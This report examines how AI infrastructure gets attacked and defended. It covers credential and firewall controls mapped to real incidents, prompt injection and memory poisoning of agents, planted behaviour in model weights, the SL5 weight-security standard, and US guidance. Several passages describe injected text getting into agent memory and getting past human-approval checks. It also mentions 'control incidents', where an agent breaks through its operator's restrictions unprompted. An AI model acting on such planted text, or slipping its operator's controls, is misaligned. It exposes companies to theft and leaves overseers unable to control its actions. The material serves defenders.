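Schwed and Palo Alto Networks both cite the survey's finding that 99% of organizations had suffered an attack on their AI systems within a year. Palo Alto Networks treats the figure as a reason to strengthen cloud security, while Schwed thinks it shows that companies are defending the wrong boundaries. The figure is weak evidence for either conclusion. Only 75% of the organizations ran AI in production, so at least 24% reported an attack despite having no AI in production. They may have counted failed attempts, or attacks on tools they had bought or were still testing. The press release describes the targets as "AI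 apps and services", which is a very broad category (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as cloud security. If the term covers only the settings of a company's own cloud account, it excludes the thefts at Drift and Fireworks, where the supplier lost the data or the keys. But the NSA's list of cloud weaknesses includes the supply chain, and cloud administrators already use most of the remedies Schwed proposes. These include removing permanent access, granting permissions only when a task needs them and recording every change to an agent's permissions.

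### Six controls and the incidents they would have changed

No one seems to have measured how much any of these controls reduces attacks on AI systems. Microsoft recommended several of them after its three investigations but gave no figures for their effect. Most of the evidence comes from incidents in which a company lacked a control or an attacker got around it.

| Control | What it would have stopped or limited | What it would have missed | Main cost |
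|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | The October use of a LiteLLM key exposed in May | The three-minute export from Cloudflare | Programs stop if they cannot renew a credential |
| Least privilege | The changes to LiteLLM's release rules, and much of the Vercel breach | Theft of provider keys from a gateway that needs them | Agents fail when a task needs more access |
| Login by default | The Ray campaigns and free use of open Ollama servers | The Kestra break-in, where attackers probably bypassed the login | An extra step during installation |
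| Limits on outbound traffic | Sending stolen keys out of LiteLLM and RAGFlow | Use of Drift's tokens from the attacker's own machines | Somebody has to maintain a list of permitted destinations |
| Isolated builds | The theft of LiteLLM's publishing token in March | The October release, which the real pipeline built | Slower releases |
| Logging | Intrusions that last for days or months | Thefts that finish in minutes | False alarms, and another copy of sensitive text |

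**Short-lived credentials** work best when a key leaks by accident, because whoever finds it usually cannot renew it. They do less against an attacker who is still inside the system and can request new ones, as in the Capital One breach. If a model provider issues only permanent keys, the best its customers can do is replace them on a schedule.

The case for **least privilege** rests mostly on logic, since an attacker cannot use access that an account never had. Some of the work, such as deleting the inactive roles that Tenable found, takes almost no effort. Limiting the permissions of active agents is harder because their needs are less predictable. Schwed suggests asking a person to approve high-impact actions, which lets an agent keep some wider permissions. In tests by Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, approval prompts did not always prevent the action.

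**Login by default** has the strongest evidence of the six defences, because the share of installations open to strangers is far smaller for Open WebUI than for Ollama.

A login can have flaws of its own, however, and in two of Microsoft's three cases attackers probably bypassed the login. Microsoft therefore advises companies to keep management pages off the public internet, so that outsiders cannot reach a faulty login. Staff who work from home then need a private connection to them. Companies also have to install fixes quickly, but in the survey by Palo Alto Networks, 82% of organizations took more than a week to deploy a fix to their code. Attackers began targeting LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw in less than a week.

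**Limits on outbound traffic** work only if the rules are strict, as Microsoft's report shows. The code in RAGFlow sent stolen keys to a bare IP address on an unusual port, which even a simple firewall rule could have blocked. The miner in the Kestra case used port 443, the standard port for secure websites, so a rule that filters by port would have let it through. In the LiteLLM case, the attackers used a service that gives any IP address a domain name, which helped them get past filters that judge sites by reputation. A list of permitted destinations would have blocked all three.

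Such a list can still miss DNS lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's numerical address, because firewalls often let them through. The LiteLLM attackers also hid signals in these lookups, and Microsoft recommends filtering and recording them too.

A gateway needs to contact only its database, a few model providers and perhaps some tools, so its list of allowed destinations can be short. Researchers download packages, models and datasets from many sites, so a short list would constantly get in their way. In the second Ray campaign, the attackers kept their software on GitLab and GitHub, which most research clusters would probably have allowed.

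**Isolated builds** had something close to a real test in October, when LiteLLM's rebuilt pipeline hindered an attacker until the attacker used the owner's token to turn off its rules. A company therefore also has to prevent everyday accounts and agents from turning off those rules.

These defences also slow releases, and companies other than LiteLLM are under pressure to release quickly. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 52% of teams released code every week but only 18% could fix vulnerabilities at that pace, and 31% of respondents worried that security checks would slow development.

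**Logging** can give an early warning. An alert about the RAGFlow server's first contact with the attackers' address might have let the owner stop the intrusion before it reached any keys. But Microsoft could not tell from the records which flaw the attackers had used, because everything happened inside the application's own process. Microsoft also warns that a single suspicious command may be an administrator's normal work, so it suggests looking for several signs together, such as a gateway that starts a command program, reads stored secrets and then contacts an unknown server.

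Even with good logs, many organizations would respond too slowly to prevent a theft. Most respondents to Palo Alto Networks' survey said they detected threats within 24 hours, but 30% took more than a day to resolve them. The attacker behind LiteLLM's October release was testing stolen credentials the same day.

AI systems also need fuller logs than most cloud services. An ordinary log may show that an agent sent an email but not what it had read beforehand. In CyberScoop, Schwed recommends recording the text the model received, the tools it called and the rules in force at the time. Investigators need this information to recognize prompt injection, because the agent's actions can otherwise look legitimate. These logs need the same access restrictions as the documents copied into them.

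### Hidden instructions and unreadable weights

These controls can limit what a deceived agent does, but none of them reliably stops the deception, and a language model remains a confused deputy. If malicious text arrives in an email that the agent is supposed to read, a firewall doesn't help, and requiring a login doesn't stop a correctly logged-in agent from acting on the text.

The problem gets worse when an agent keeps notes between sessions. Microsoft reports that an attacker who can put text where an agent will read it can often get that text into the agent's memory, most commonly by email. Deleting the email would not remove the text from memory. In some of Microsoft's tests, a false policy stored in memory also got around the requirement for human approval.

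Attackers on cloud servers leave things behind too, such as the login key that the LiteLLM attackers added to a service account. An administrator can find such a key by comparing the list of keys with the people who should have one. A note reading "this supplier's invoices need no approval" is harder to check, because it might be a real instruction from the finance department, and only someone who knows the company's rules could tell.

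Model weights have no close cloud equivalent either, because nobody can read them like code to find out how the model will behave. Schwed points out that a company that hosts a model itself still relies on whoever trained it and chose its data. A private server can protect the weights from theft, but it doesn't remove any behaviour planted during training.

Because inspecting the file is not enough, a company has to keep watching what the model does. NIST (2026) offers a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

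In publicly reported incidents, hidden instructions and tampered weights have caused far less damage than stolen keys and open servers. A company that still uses its gateway's default master key should change it before worrying about triggers hidden in a model. The balance could change as companies give agents more authority, because a successful prompt injection can do more harm when the agent can move money or change records.

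### SL5, the strict extreme

A few AI developers hold model weights that the world's best-equipped spies might want, and ordinary cloud controls were not designed to stop such attackers. The strictest option for these developers is Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organization. The report focused on weights because a thief who has them can misuse the model almost without restraint.

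Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into specific requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026 and published in May. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025. Its participants include AI developers, data centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart and colleagues thank security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but note that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

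The standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with up to $1 billion and the support of a state. It has three main technical barriers:

- **A separate network.** The network where people develop, train and use the protected models has no connection to the outside world. It can span several buildings, but each link between them needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.
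- **Enclaves for the weights.** Inside that network, only machines in a smaller isolated area can access the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed.
- **A limit on outgoing data.** Hardware restricts how fast data can leave an enclave, even if an attacker controls the software inside.

The third barrier relies on the fact that weights are much larger than the answers a model gives. The shortest time a thief would need to copy them out is:

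Time = size of the weights ÷ maximum outgoing speed

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and outgoing data is limited to 100 kilobytes per second. These numbers are invented, and the draft leaves each developer to set its own limit. The connection could carry about 40 pages of plain text every second, but copying the weights would take almost four months even if the thief used all of it, and the developer would have that long to notice. A gigabyte of research notes could be copied in under three hours, so the limit does little to protect smaller secrets.

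SL5 would slow research considerably. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code must pass testing first. Moving large files between enclaves would mean carrying encrypted drives between sites, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned from the protected areas, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet. According to the draft, current AI chips have gaps in their security features, and improvements will probably take chip makers years.

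Even these measures do not solve the problem of hostile text. Outside data has to wait in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review anything suspicious. But Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and think the best existing methods are insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. A poisoned document could pass the screening and enter the isolated network with the rest of the training data.

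Very few assets could justify all this. The clearest candidate is the weights of a model that can do AI research with little human help, because a rival state could use a stolen copy to speed up its own progress. The draft mainly covers this case, but it also covers the research and software that would let someone build a similar model, and the model's inputs and outputs.

SL5 is a poor fit for a model that a developer sells to the public, because the isolated network has no public services. The developer would have to run a copy outside the network, and an attacker could try to steal that copy. SL5 would make no sense for open weights. It also would not suit a hospital, however sensitive its records, because doctors have to reach the system from many places and the files are small enough to leak through a slow connection.

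The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months. It isn't asking them to adopt it immediately. Secure buildings and new chips take years to plan, so a developer that waited until it had a model that needed SL5 would be too late.

### Official guidance and the White House accord

Most companies need more ordinary advice, and much of the official US guidance on securing AI is still in draft. Some of these documents have new titles because an executive order of September 29, 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

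NIST's main project is a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The comment period ended on January 30, 2026, and NIST held working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

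A second project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. An "overlay" tells organizations which of these controls matter for one kind of system and how to apply them, and the SL5 draft is also an overlay. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* records the project's change of name in October 2026. The previous update, a discussion draft from January (NIST, 2026), covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as software that estimates whether a borrower will repay, so it offers little help to a company worried about its agents.

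Newer documents give agents more attention. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI that focuses on agents and ways to protect them, with comments open until December 18. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published in its first full version in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents.

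The three agencies take a position between Schwed's and the cloud vendors'. They build on existing cybersecurity practice and stress its importance, but add that agents raise new issues because they act on their own and can be skilled at hacking. One example is what they call a control incident, in which an agent breaks through its operator's restrictions although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. Cloud security plans, by contrast, usually assume a person is behind an intrusion.

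The White House has asked the largest developers for promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on December 3.

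Each company has to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

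The standards may do little for the security of AI infrastructure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wants controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This concerns what a model does, so a company could meet that requirement while leaving a provider key in a public repository. The accord also covers only the six companies that signed it, and places no duties on the developers of open-source gateways, on model hosts such as Fireworks, or on the many companies that run their own inference servers.
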